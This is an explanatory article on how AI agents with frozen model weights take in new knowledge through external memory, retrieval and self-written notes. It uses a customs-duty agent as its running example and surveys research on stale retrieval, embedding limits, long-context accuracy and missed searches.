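# Updating an AI agent's knowledge through external memory while its weights stay frozen

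## What does it mean to update an AI agent whose weights stay fixed?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It stores what it learns in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers usually stop changing the weights once they release a model, though the world keeps changing. Companies increasingly use these models to run agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, instructions and usually some form of memory. An agent can still take in new information while the weights stay fixed, because the software around the model can store information outside the network and add the relevant part to the model's input when a task calls for it. Researchers call this external memory, retrieval augmentation or non-parametric learning ("parameters" is another word for weights).

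### Weights, tokens and context

Developers train a language model by running enormous quantities of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights so that the text that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Facts get into the weights as a by-product. If many documents give the duty on some product as 5%, the trained model will tend to produce "5%" after a question about that duty. The figure is spread across billions of weights rather than stored in any single one. This makes it hard to establish why a model behaved as it did, as Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers move functions out of the model and into the software around it.

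A model reads text as tokens, which are also the units its provider bills for. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, though the ratio depends on the model. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words for one Claude model and about 555,000 for another. A model's context is all the tokens it receives for one response: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the model's earlier output.

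The model keeps nothing between responses. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes language models as memory-less functions. A chat seems continuous only because the software resends the whole conversation with every new message.

The weights also cannot reflect anything written after training ended. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, has a training data cut-off of May 2026 according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page, so it was about two months out of date at release. Anthropic does not plan to retire it before 24 July 2027, when the gap will be fourteen months. Coverage can also thin out before the cut-off. Anthropic distinguishes the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the training data ended in July 2025 while the reliable knowledge cutoff was January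 2025. Coverage probably thins out because people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so the training data contains few documents about the latest events.

### The agent loop

Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent built on a language model as the model plus a harness, the ordinary code that controls how the model is used. The harness assembles the context and calls the model. If the output is a request for a tool, such as a database query or a web search, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished.

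Suppose a customs broker runs an agent that advises importers. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every context, includes an instruction to give importers accurate advice on the duty they owe. The duty on bicycle helmets was 5% when the developer trained the underlying model, but the government has since raised it to 8%. An importer with a €40,000 shipment of helmets asks what she will have to pay. The agent answers €2,000, but the correct amount is €3,200.

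### Three places for the new rate

The broker could try to put the 8% rate into the weights through retraining, fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training on selected examples) or knowledge editing (altering a limited set of weights to change one association). Zhou and colleagues warn that all of these risk unintended side effects on other capabilities, so the broker would want to check whether the agent still gives the right duty on motorcycle helmets and whether anything unrelated has got worse. If the update works, the agent has the new rate in every conversation without anyone supplying it again.

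The context is much easier to change than the weights. If the importer pastes the government's notice into the chat, the model will very probably use the 8% rate and work out €3,200. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from material in the context while the weights stay the same. It lasts only as long as the conversation, so when the next importer opens a new session without the notice, the model answers €2,000 again. The broker could put the notice in the system prompt so that the harness sends it every time, which would be sensible for one rate. With a full tariff schedule, though, the broker would pay for all of it at every call, and Zhou and colleagues note that models use long prompts unevenly and often miss material in the middle.

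That leaves a store outside the model. The broker adds a record with the product, the 8% rate, its effective date and the notice it came from. When a question about bicycle helmets arrives, the harness searches the store and copies the record into the context ahead of the question. The record remains after the session ends, and every copy of the agent that reads the same store can use the new rate immediately.

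The store affects the model only through the context, so the new rate has to be there, in tokens, each time somebody needs it. The weights still make 5% the likely answer, so if the search fails to find the record, the importer gets an answer of €2,000 with no sign that anything went wrong.

Zhou and colleagues describe the store as turning recall into recognition. The model no longer has to produce the rate from its weights and only has to use the rate it is given. They say language models are much better at using supplied information than at recalling it, and the whole approach depends on that.

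### A fixed function with a changing input

The same point fits in one line of mathematics. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $x_t$, which may be a user's message or the output of a tool, and samples an action $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta\big(a \mid g,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ x_t\big)$$

Here $g$ denotes the instructions, $M_t$ the contents of the store at that moment, and $R(M_t, x_t)$ what the search returns from the store given the observation. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible action. The formula comes from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of memory systems, with small changes of notation.

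With $\theta$ frozen, $\pi_\theta$ is a fixed function, so identical inputs give identical probabilities, though the sampled answer may vary between runs. But $M_t$ is one of the inputs. If the record in the store changes while the instructions and the importer's question stay the same, the probabilities over answers shift from €2,000 towards €3,200.

*Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper about an agent that rewrites its own library of skills, has a version of the formula that splits the agent's behaviour into a part that changes and a part that does not:

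$$\pi^{\mu}(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

For each item $c$ in the store, $\mu$ is the probability that the search picks that item in situation $s$, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the frozen model then takes action $a$. Suppose the broker has added the 8% record but forgotten to delete an old one with 5%. Say, with made-up numbers, that the search picks the new record with probability 0.9, and the model answers €3,200 with probability 0.98 when it sees the new record and 0.02 when it sees the old one. The agent then gives the right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.88. Deleting the old record raises this to 0.98 without changing $\theta$ or $p_{\text{LLM}}$.

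So an agent can change even when its model is frozen. The importer deals with $\pi^{\mu}$, which can change whenever somebody edits the store.

Often that somebody is the agent itself. Du adds a second equation, in which the store at the next step depends on the present store and on what has just happened:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The function $U$ writes to the store and tidies it, $o_t$ is the feedback from the environment, and $r_t$ is any signal of success or failure. The two equations form a loop because the agent's actions determine what goes into the store, which shapes what the agent does next. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. If the customs agent concludes from the helmet case that 8% now applies to all sports goods and saves that as a note, it will overcharge people for tennis rackets until someone finds the note.

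### Why operators freeze the weights

According to *Memento-Skills*, most agents run on frozen models because continual updates take so much data and computing power. *Memento* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of work, also cites the danger of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages abilities the network already had.

The rest of the reason has to do with control. An operator who has tested one set of weights can go on using exactly that set. Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, identifies each model by a name, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the model behind a name "remains constant for the lifetime of that ID". Every copy of the agent that calls the same ID therefore runs on the same model, and a fault that turns up in one copy can be looked for in all the others. Each weight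 update would start the testing again. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, count "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the costs that put many organisations off. (They build a memory product for agents, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is a fair description of the work involved.)

Frozen weights also make updates easy to undo. If the customs agent starts giving strange advice, the broker can empty the memory store or restore last week's copy, and the model is still the one that passed the tests. Undoing a weight update requires the old weights, which a broker who rents the model through an API may never have had.

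The guarantee covers only the model, but importers talk to the agent, which is the model plus its memory store. Any testing the broker did on launch day covered the model with the store as it was then. Six months and several thousand records later, the weights are the same, but nobody has tested them with the current store.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were attaching memory to neural networks well before anyone built agents on language models. Du starts this history around 2014 and 2015 with Neural Turing Machines and Memory Networks, small networks that learned during training how to use external memory slots.

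A result much closer to today's practice came from Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*. They took a language model that was already trained and left it alone. They ran it once over a body of text, and at every position they saved the vector (a list of numbers) with which the model represented the text so far, together with the word that actually came next. To predict a new word, their system found the 1,024 saved positions with the most similar vectors, looked at which words had followed there, and blended that distribution with the model's own:

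$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

The measure was perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty about the next word as, roughly, a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, and to 15.79 with the addition of a cache of recent words from the document at hand.

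In that test the store held the same text the model had trained on, so the gain came from better access to old material, especially rare names and facts. Another experiment bears more directly on updating. A model trained only on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books. With a store built from other books, and no further training, it reached 20.47. A model trained on books from the start reached 11.89. The store closed a bit over 60% of the gap, which is a lot for no training, but the model trained on books was still well ahead.

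*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term retrieval-augmented generation. Khandelwal and colleagues had mixed retrieved data into the model's output, but Lewis and colleagues put it into the input, as agents do today, by adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to the question. Their store held 21 million passages of 100 words each, and the model that wrote the answers had 400 million weights, which is very small by present standards.

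Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built one store from each date's copy of Wikipedia, and asked the same model questions such as who the President of Peru was. With the 2016 store, it named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly, and with the 2018 store, it named 68% of the 2018 ones. When the store and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% (2018 store, 2016 leaders) and 4% (2016 store, 2018 leaders). Swapping the store brought the system up to date, but 82 questions is a small sample, and about three in ten answers were wrong even with the right store. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model beforehand to answer questions from retrieved passages, so the weights were frozen only from that point on.

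Later systems mostly skipped that preparation. Zhou and colleagues describe how developers began supplying instructions and retrieved evidence at run time, with no training step, to models that could already use them. Larger stores also helped. By Du's account, RETRO, a 2022 system with 7.5 billion weights and a store of two trillion tokens, rivalled a model of 175 billion weights on 10 of 16 benchmarks. Reflexion, from 2023, had an agent write a critique of its own failed attempts and read it before trying again, so the store held the agent's own experience instead of an encyclopedia, as in earlier systems.

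Looking up one changed number is an easy case, and it leaves open how much an agent can learn this way. If the government replaced percentage duties with a scheme based on a concept found nowhere in the training text, could a frozen model learn it by reading about it? The instruction to give importers accurate advice also reaches the model as text, in the same context as the retrieved records and the importer's messages, and the formula does not separate them. Does the agent's goal stay the same as the other text accumulates? And how much does this arrangement cost, if the broker pays for the tokens in the 8% record every time someone asks about helmets but would pay for a weight update only once?

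## How does retrieval bring new facts to the model, and where does it fail?

The broker's 8% record can't affect the model's answer until a search puts it in the context. With a few dozen records, someone could write rules by hand to match records to questions. But a real store may hold hundreds of thousands of notices, rulings and emails, so developers need a general way to find the few that matter. Most developers build it from the same steps.

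### From document to context

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, because a whole regulation would take up too much of the context and may cover forty products. Splitting can lose information. If a notice's starting date is in the first paragraph and its rates are in a table two pages later, the passage with the 8% has no date, so later steps cannot identify it as newer than the passage with the 5%. The broker can avoid this by copying each notice's title and date into every passage from that notice.

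The older way to search the passages is to compare words. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores passage $d$ for question $q$ like this:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ in the question, and $f(t,d)$ is the number of times each one occurs in the passage. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, so in a store full of duty notices "helmet" gets much more weight than "duty". $|d|$ is the length of the passage and $L$ is the average length. $k_1$ controls how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much long passages are penalized. BM25 only matches words, so if the new notice says "protective headgear for cyclists", it scores zero for a question about bicycle helmets.

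The newer way is to compare meanings. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, in current systems often a list of 1,000 to 4,000 numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness runs every passage through it once and saves the vectors. When a question arrives, the same network turns the question into a vector $q$, and the search looks for the passages with the most similar vectors $v$. If all the vectors have length one, the usual measure is simply

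$$\text{sim}(q,v)=\sum_i q_i v_i$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. This is fast even over millions of passages, since the network only has to process the question. The drawback is that the network compressed each passage without knowing what anyone would ask about it.

Many developers run both searches and merge the lists. They may then add a reranker, typically a cross-encoder, a network that takes the question and one passage together and scores how well they match. It can pick up details that a vector loses, but it must run once for each question-passage pair, so it scores only the first fifty or hundred candidates. It can't recover a passage that both searches missed. Finally, the harness copies the best $k$ passages into the context ahead of the question.

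### An old notice that outranks the new one

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, which measured how much a text concerns bicycle helmets, amounts to pay, and changes in the law, in that order. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such readable meaning.) The importer's question, "What duty will I pay on bicycle helmets?", would get the vector (0.80, 0.60, 0.00).

| Notice in the store | Vector | Similarity to the question |
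|---|---|---|
| Old: "Bicycle helmets: 5%" | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 0.96 |
| "Motorcycle helmets: 6%" | (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) | 0.86 |
| New: "Amendment: in the entry for bicycle helmets, for 5% read 8%" | (0.64, 0.48, 0.60) | 0.80 |

The new notice ranks last because it is worded as an amendment and the importer did not ask about amendments. If the harness inserts only the top two passages, the agent gets the old rate and the motorcycle rate, and it answers with the wrong amount, €2,000, for which it can even cite an official notice.

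An outdated fact and its replacement often match a question almost equally well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where incidental wording decides which version ranks first. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found that ordinary retrieval returned the outdated value 15–40% of the time when the system had to give an answer. Yadav sells a product that addresses the problem, so these figures need independent confirmation.

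The simplest remedy is to use dates. The broker could rank passages by a weighted average of similarity and recency, where recency runs from 0 for the oldest notices to 1 for this week's. Say the old helmet notice has a recency of 0.1 and the new one 0.9. The new notice ranks above the old one once the weight on recency exceeds one sixth. If the weight exceeds three quarters, however, this week's notice about wine glasses (similarity 0.5, recency 1) ranks above both. The range between those limits is wide here, but the broker has to use the same weights for every question.

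*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on medical advice that had later changed. Outdated passages flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. A reranker that took dates into account cut such errors by 4.6 to 10 points, provided the dates were accurate. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that search methods that favour recent passages also lose relevant ones.

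With versioning, the broker stores each rate as a record with a product, a property and a value, and a new value for the same product and property closes the old record. Yadav's system uses such a rule and, by Yadav's account, cut the rate of superseded answers to about zero. *VersionRAG* (2025) reports 90% accuracy on its own test of documents with several versions, against 58% for plain retrieval. The closed record stays in the store with an end date, so the agent can still give the old 5% rate for a shipment that cleared customs before the change.

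If the broker deletes the old notice, that answer is lost, and retrieval may still miss the new rate. In the table above, the motorcycle notice would then rank first, so a harness that inserts only one passage would still give the importer the wrong figure.

Versioning depends on recognising that two notices concern the same product. Otherwise, "bicycle helmets" and "protective headgear for cyclists" might end up as two records that both look current. Old values can also come back if, for example, the harness re-imports last year's notice and a rule that uses the latest entry restores 5%. A guard that blocks retired values prevents this, but it could also block a correct update if the government returned the rate to 5%. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests a memory system with and without such a guard, but the researchers added the guard after seeing the failure and tested it on the same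 cases. They also point out that a system can give fewer stale answers by refusing more questions, which makes it less useful.

### Agents that write their own searches

The pipeline described so far runs one search with the user's own words. Developers can instead give the model a search tool and let it write its own queries. The customs agent might search for "bicycle helmet duty", see that the top notice is five years old, search again for "amendment bicycle helmets", and find the 8% rate. That would fix the ranking error without changing the vectors.

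Current agents are good at finding facts when the question makes clear what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the release page for its flagship model, reports a score of 91.5% on BrowseComp, a web search test deliberately built around evidence that is hard to locate. Knowing when to stop seems to be harder. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that search for answers nobody has and then attempt an answer, even though the same models correctly declined when they had no search tool. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stop querying a source after judging it useless.

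### What a single vector cannot represent

Some failures of similarity search come from geometry, whatever the quality of the embedding model. If each embedding were a single number, every passage would be a point on a line. Notices about gloves, helmets, lights and locks might sit at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The question is also a point on the line, and a search for the two nearest notices always returns neighbours: gloves and helmets, helmets and lights, or lights and locks. The search can never return the other three of the six possible pairs, so an importer who asks about helmets and locks will get only one of the notices she needs. Rearranging the points only changes which three pairs are impossible.

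A second number puts the notices on a plane. With three of them at the corners of a triangle and the fourth in the middle, all six pairs are possible. Larger stores need more dimensions, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated a minimum. Take $n$ passages with vectors of length one and $d$ numbers each. Suppose that for every possible set of $k$ passages there has to be some question that returns exactly that set, with every passage in the set scoring at least $2\gamma$ higher than every passage outside it. Then

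$$d \ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible sets. The proof counts how many question vectors fit into the space. Take two questions that return different sets. Each must rank some passage clearly above another that the other question ranks the opposite way round, and this forces the two question vectors at least $2\gamma$ apart. So a ball of radius $\gamma$ around each question vector touches none of the others. All these balls fit inside one large ball of radius $1+\gamma$, and dividing the volumes shows that there is room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them. The number of sets cannot be larger than that.

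With $\gamma = 0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard for real models, the minimum number of dimensions is:

| Passages in the store | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |

Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The bound therefore rules out sets of a thousand documents but not pairs. But the bound is only a minimum. To find how many dimensions pairs actually require, Weller and colleagues replaced the embedding model with an optimiser that placed the vectors directly, with full knowledge of the test questions. For 100 documents it needed more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives a minimum of 4. Extrapolating from these small experiments,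 they estimate that 1,024 dimensions are enough for every pair only up to about 4 million documents, and 4,096 up to about 250 million, but that is a long extrapolation.

The LIMIT test looks trivial. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question has exactly two correct documents. These all come from a group of 46, and the questions use nearly every possible pair within it. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. When the store held only those 46 documents, the best model still put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. Fine-tuning an embedding model on similar questions barely helped.

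BM25 scored almost perfectly because it in effect gives every word its own dimension. But replacing the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", lowered BM25's score by more than 89% and a Qwen embedding model's by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them all at once with all 46 documents.

The dimension limit does not explain all of this. Weller and colleagues' optimiser fitted the 46-document version into 12 dimensions, while the models that failed it have 1,024 or more. This suggests a weakness in how developers build and train embedding models, which might be fixable. Users may never ask for most of the possible combinations, but the researchers argue that people and search agents increasingly ask for arbitrary ones, with several conditions joined by "and" and "or". The customs agent could probably get around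 the limit by splitting a question about helmets and locks into two searches.

### Does accuracy fall as the context grows?

Another response to bad ranking is to return more passages and let the model find the relevant ones. Returning three passages instead of two would have included the 8% notice. Several models now accept a million tokens, so the broker could insert hundreds of notices every time, but this helps only if the model can still use them.

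In 2025, models often failed to use facts that were present in a long context. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking about it, at eight lengths and eleven positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence. Adding one similar but wrong sentence lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. In a second experiment, the models answered 306 questions about past conversations, given either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better with the short version. When asked how many days lay between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not contain the dates, although it did. Chroma makes a retrieval database, so it benefits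 if long contexts look bad, but *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found the same pattern. All 26 models tested at both lengths did worse with 128,000 tokens than with 32,000, by a median of 10.4 points.

Researchers disagree about whether length itself causes the loss. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports drops of 13.9% to 85% on mathematics, question answering and coding, even where the models could retrieve everything relevant. Part of the evidence came from hiding the extra text from the model while leaving its positions in the sequence occupied. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated this on a retrieval task and found that hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. The method may therefore mostly measure the effect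 of position gaps that a model never encounters in training.

In Liu's own task the context contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the river's code. With neutral text around it, a small Qwen model stayed at 96% accuracy or better up to 32,000 tokens. With statements of the same form around it, including other codes for the river, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Liu explains this by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Every earlier token gets a score. If the evidence scores $s_e$ and the other tokens score $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the evidence receives this share $A$ of the attention:

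$$A=\frac{e^{s_e}}{e^{s_e}+e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+\dots}$$

A few near-copies of the evidence add much more to the denominator of the fraction than thousands of irrelevant tokens with low scores. Across 126,473 trials on five models, a measure of this fraction explained 35–58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained at most 8%.

Nothing in the text marks which of two codes for the river is the right one, so some of the loss comes from questions that no reader could answer with confidence. Still, in contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, codes for things other than the river did almost no harm. If that carries over to larger models (Liu's had at most 3 billion weights), dozens of notices about other products would do the customs agent little harm, but one stray 5% notice about bicycle helmets could do a great deal. Length alone can also do harm, since padding with blank space lowered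 the same small model's score on a general-knowledge exam from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, ran a similar comparison on much stronger models. One test scatters short facts through pages of old books, up to 32,000 tokens. Cutting each text to a quarter of its length while keeping all the facts raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 33% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.7 (73% both times) and GPT-5.5 (93% and 95%) did not improve significantly. When Arjmandi cut text from the middle regardless of content, GPT-5.5 fell from 92% to 31%. With a strong model, then, discarding a needed passage does far more damage than keeping some useless ones, at least at these lengths.

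The newest models do almost as well on very long inputs as on shorter ones in one well-known test. The user in a very long conversation makes eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an article on a personal site, listed scores as of March 2026 of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. In September OpenAI reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in that range. Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so its accuracy still falls slightly as the input grows. OpenAI measured its models' September scores itself and gave none for competitors.

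Finding one reply is easier than working with many parts of a long text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on contexts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic tasks, but the performance of all of them collapsed as the tasks got harder. OpenAI's release page for Astra gives long-context results only for the test with the repeated requests, so it is unclear whether the newest models would do well on harder tasks.

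### When the agent does not think to search

Retrieval can only help if the agent searches. An agent that decides for itself when to search might not search if its weights already supply an answer, because nothing about that answer shows that it is outdated.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) measures how often models with search miss a changed fact when a request depends on it without mentioning it. Asked whether the Bayeux Tapestry Museum is open, Gemini 3.1 Pro searches and finds that it is closed until October 2027. Asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it recommends the museum as an afternoon stop without checking. The test uses deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the training data of all eight models ended. Each event has a direct question ("Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?") and a request that depends on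 the answer, such as one for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword. The test includes a request only if the model, with search off, recommended the person three times out of three, so if the name disappeared with search on, the model had very probably found the news.

The table has the results for deaths, with each company's own search tool. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

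| Model | Direct question, high effort | Indirect request, low effort | Indirect request, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54.0% | 87.5% |

The gap was smaller for officials who had left their posts, perhaps because everyone expects officials to change. Phukan and colleagues also ran all the models with the same search tool and logged every query. On the requests about deaths, nearly every failure occurred mainly because the model had not searched or had searched for something else. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68% of these requests at low effort and on 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost four times out of five, about as often as the other models. High effort helped almost entirely because it led models to search when they otherwise would not have.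 The instructions had given the current date and the model's knowledge cut-off and asked it to search before answering time-sensitive questions. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were not among the eight tested and may do better.

The wording of a question appears to matter a good deal to whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five small commercial models of the 2025 generation on 200 questions about that week's news and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others, but over half the news questions contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent". On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when it is necessary, both models scored about 0.84 with such a hint and under 0.6 without one. The importer's question about helmets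 contains no hint of time. Mistral Small searched on only a fifth of the news questions and often replied that it lacked the information, even though it had a search tool. Each model was given each question only once, so small differences mean little.

Training may be part of the reason agents answer without searching. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists this among the faults that develop when developers reward a search agent only for correct final answers. The reward is the same whether the agent looked the answer up or remembered it, so it does not specifically encourage the agent to check.

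The broker could have the harness search the store before every answer about duty, instead of letting the customs agent's model decide when to search. This works because the broker knows in advance that duty rates change. It would not help an importer who asks which of three suppliers will be cheapest, if one supplier's country lost its duty-free status last month and the agent never thinks to check. Phukan and colleagues suspect that telling the agent to verify every fact would help, but this takes a lot of work, because the agent must first notice what it has assumed and must also check a replacement for every candidate it rejects. They suggest that updating the weights now and then could also help. A model that has read about trade talks with the supplier's country would have a reason to check the country's status, even if it didn't know how the talks ended.

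### When the answer is spread over many documents

Some questions need several passages, and the later ones may not resemble the question. Suppose the new notice puts bicycle helmets "at the rate for sports headgear in Annex IV", and the annex gives that rate as 8%. A search for bicycle helmets finds the notice but not the annex, which never mentions them. After reading the notice, an agent can run a second search for the annex. Even finding the right passages may not be enough. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), the search ranked the correct update first at every store size, but on questions that needed two linked facts, the model still scored at least 64 points lower than with the full text in its context. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and the researchers think its limited reasoning may explain part of the gap.

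Other questions require every relevant record. If the importer asks how many products have had a duty increase this year, and the store has 400 notices of increases, all 400 are relevant. A search that returns only the best ten leads to a wrong count, however well it ranks them. Arjmandi included a counting test as a case where there is no irrelevant text to remove.

The agent could read all 400 notices, but that would take perhaps 200,000 tokens per question, and the models of spring 2026 failed on this kind of long, demanding context. The broker could do better by storing each change as a database row with the product, old rate, new rate and date, so that the agent can use the database to count changes. This gives exact answers, but only to questions about the columns someone has created. Alternatively, someone could keep a running summary of the year's changes, which a single search would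 find. The agent often writes this summary itself, so its answer is only as good as its own notes.

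## Can an agent learn from its own experience by writing notes?

Much of what a customs broker needs to know is not in any government notice. Suppose an importer claims a duty-free rate for helmets from a country with a trade agreement. The AI agent files the declaration, and the authorities hold the shipment because it has no certificate of origin. A human clerk would ask for the certificate next time. The agent's model won't remember the incident, but the harness can show it the finished conversation and its outcome, ask it for a lesson, and save the reply in the store. When another importer claims a duty-free rate, a search should find the lesson, and the agent can ask for the certificate before it files.

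This cycle of acting, getting feedback, writing and retrieving can fail at any step. The feedback may be wrong or never arrive. The model may draw the wrong lesson, for example that the authorities reject all helmets from that country. The search may miss the lesson because of its wording, as it missed the amendment to the helmet duty. Or the model may have the lesson in its context and still not apply it.

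The store can hold the incident as an event, a fact or a procedure. The event would be "On 3 March customs held a shipment of helmets because it had no certificate of origin." The fact would be "The duty-free rate requires a certificate of origin." The procedure would be "When an importer claims the duty-free rate, ask for the certificate before filing." Event records keep the most detail, but the agent has to work out what follows from them each time, and a busy broker would soon have thousands. Procedures are short and ready to use, but the agent has to decide which details matter before it knows what anyone will ask, and it loses the rest unless the store also keeps the event.

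A procedure can be much longer than a sentence. Agent developers now use the word "skill" for a folder with a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. Each skill has a one-line description, so the agent can read only the descriptions at first and open a folder when it needs one. The customs agent could have a skill for filing declarations, with a script that calculates the duty.

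### From critiques to skill libraries

Reflexion's critiques helped an agent within a single task. Voyager, also from 2023, played Minecraft and saved programs that worked to reuse for other purposes. MemGPT, from the same period, addressed the limited size of the context by moving text between the context and an outside store, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. ReasoningBank (2025) wrote short notes on strategy after both successes and failures. According to Tablan and colleagues, a language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so a wrong judgment could produce a wrong note.

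*Memento-Skills* has a more elaborate writing step. The system keeps a success rate for every skill $c$:

$$U(c)=\frac{n_{\text{succ}}(c)}{n_{\text{succ}}(c)+n_{\text{fail}}(c)}$$

In one system, a language model reads the record of each failed attempt and picks the skill most responsible for the failure. If that skill has been used enough times and its success rate is below a threshold, the system writes a new skill or restructures the old one. Otherwise, it edits the skill in place. It can then invent a test case, run the changed skill on it, and restore the old version if the test fails. On two sets of difficult questions, the system's accuracy was 13.7 and 20.8 points higher than that of a static version. During learning, though, a judge compared each answer with the correct one, which a deployed agent's operator often doesn't have.

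Skills have spread quickly outside research. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu et al., 2026) lists Claude, Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI Codex among the platforms that use a common skill format. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reports a count of about two million skills in community collections.

### Four attempts at 97 banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested the whole cycle on a benchmark where the agent handles customer service for a bank. GPT-5.2 plays the customer and follows hidden instructions. The agent isn't given the bank's rules and has to find them by searching about 700 policy documents with BM25. It uses tools to change the bank's records, and it succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one. The best published models had succeeded about 25% of the time, or about 40% when the crucial documents were already in their prompts.

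The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, and it finished the first attempt at every task before it began a second attempt at any. Tablan and colleagues compared three versions:

- The baseline agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.
- The verdict agent also had a store, empty at first, and learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded.
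- The corrections agent had the same kind of store and verdict, and after a failure it also received the full list of correct actions.

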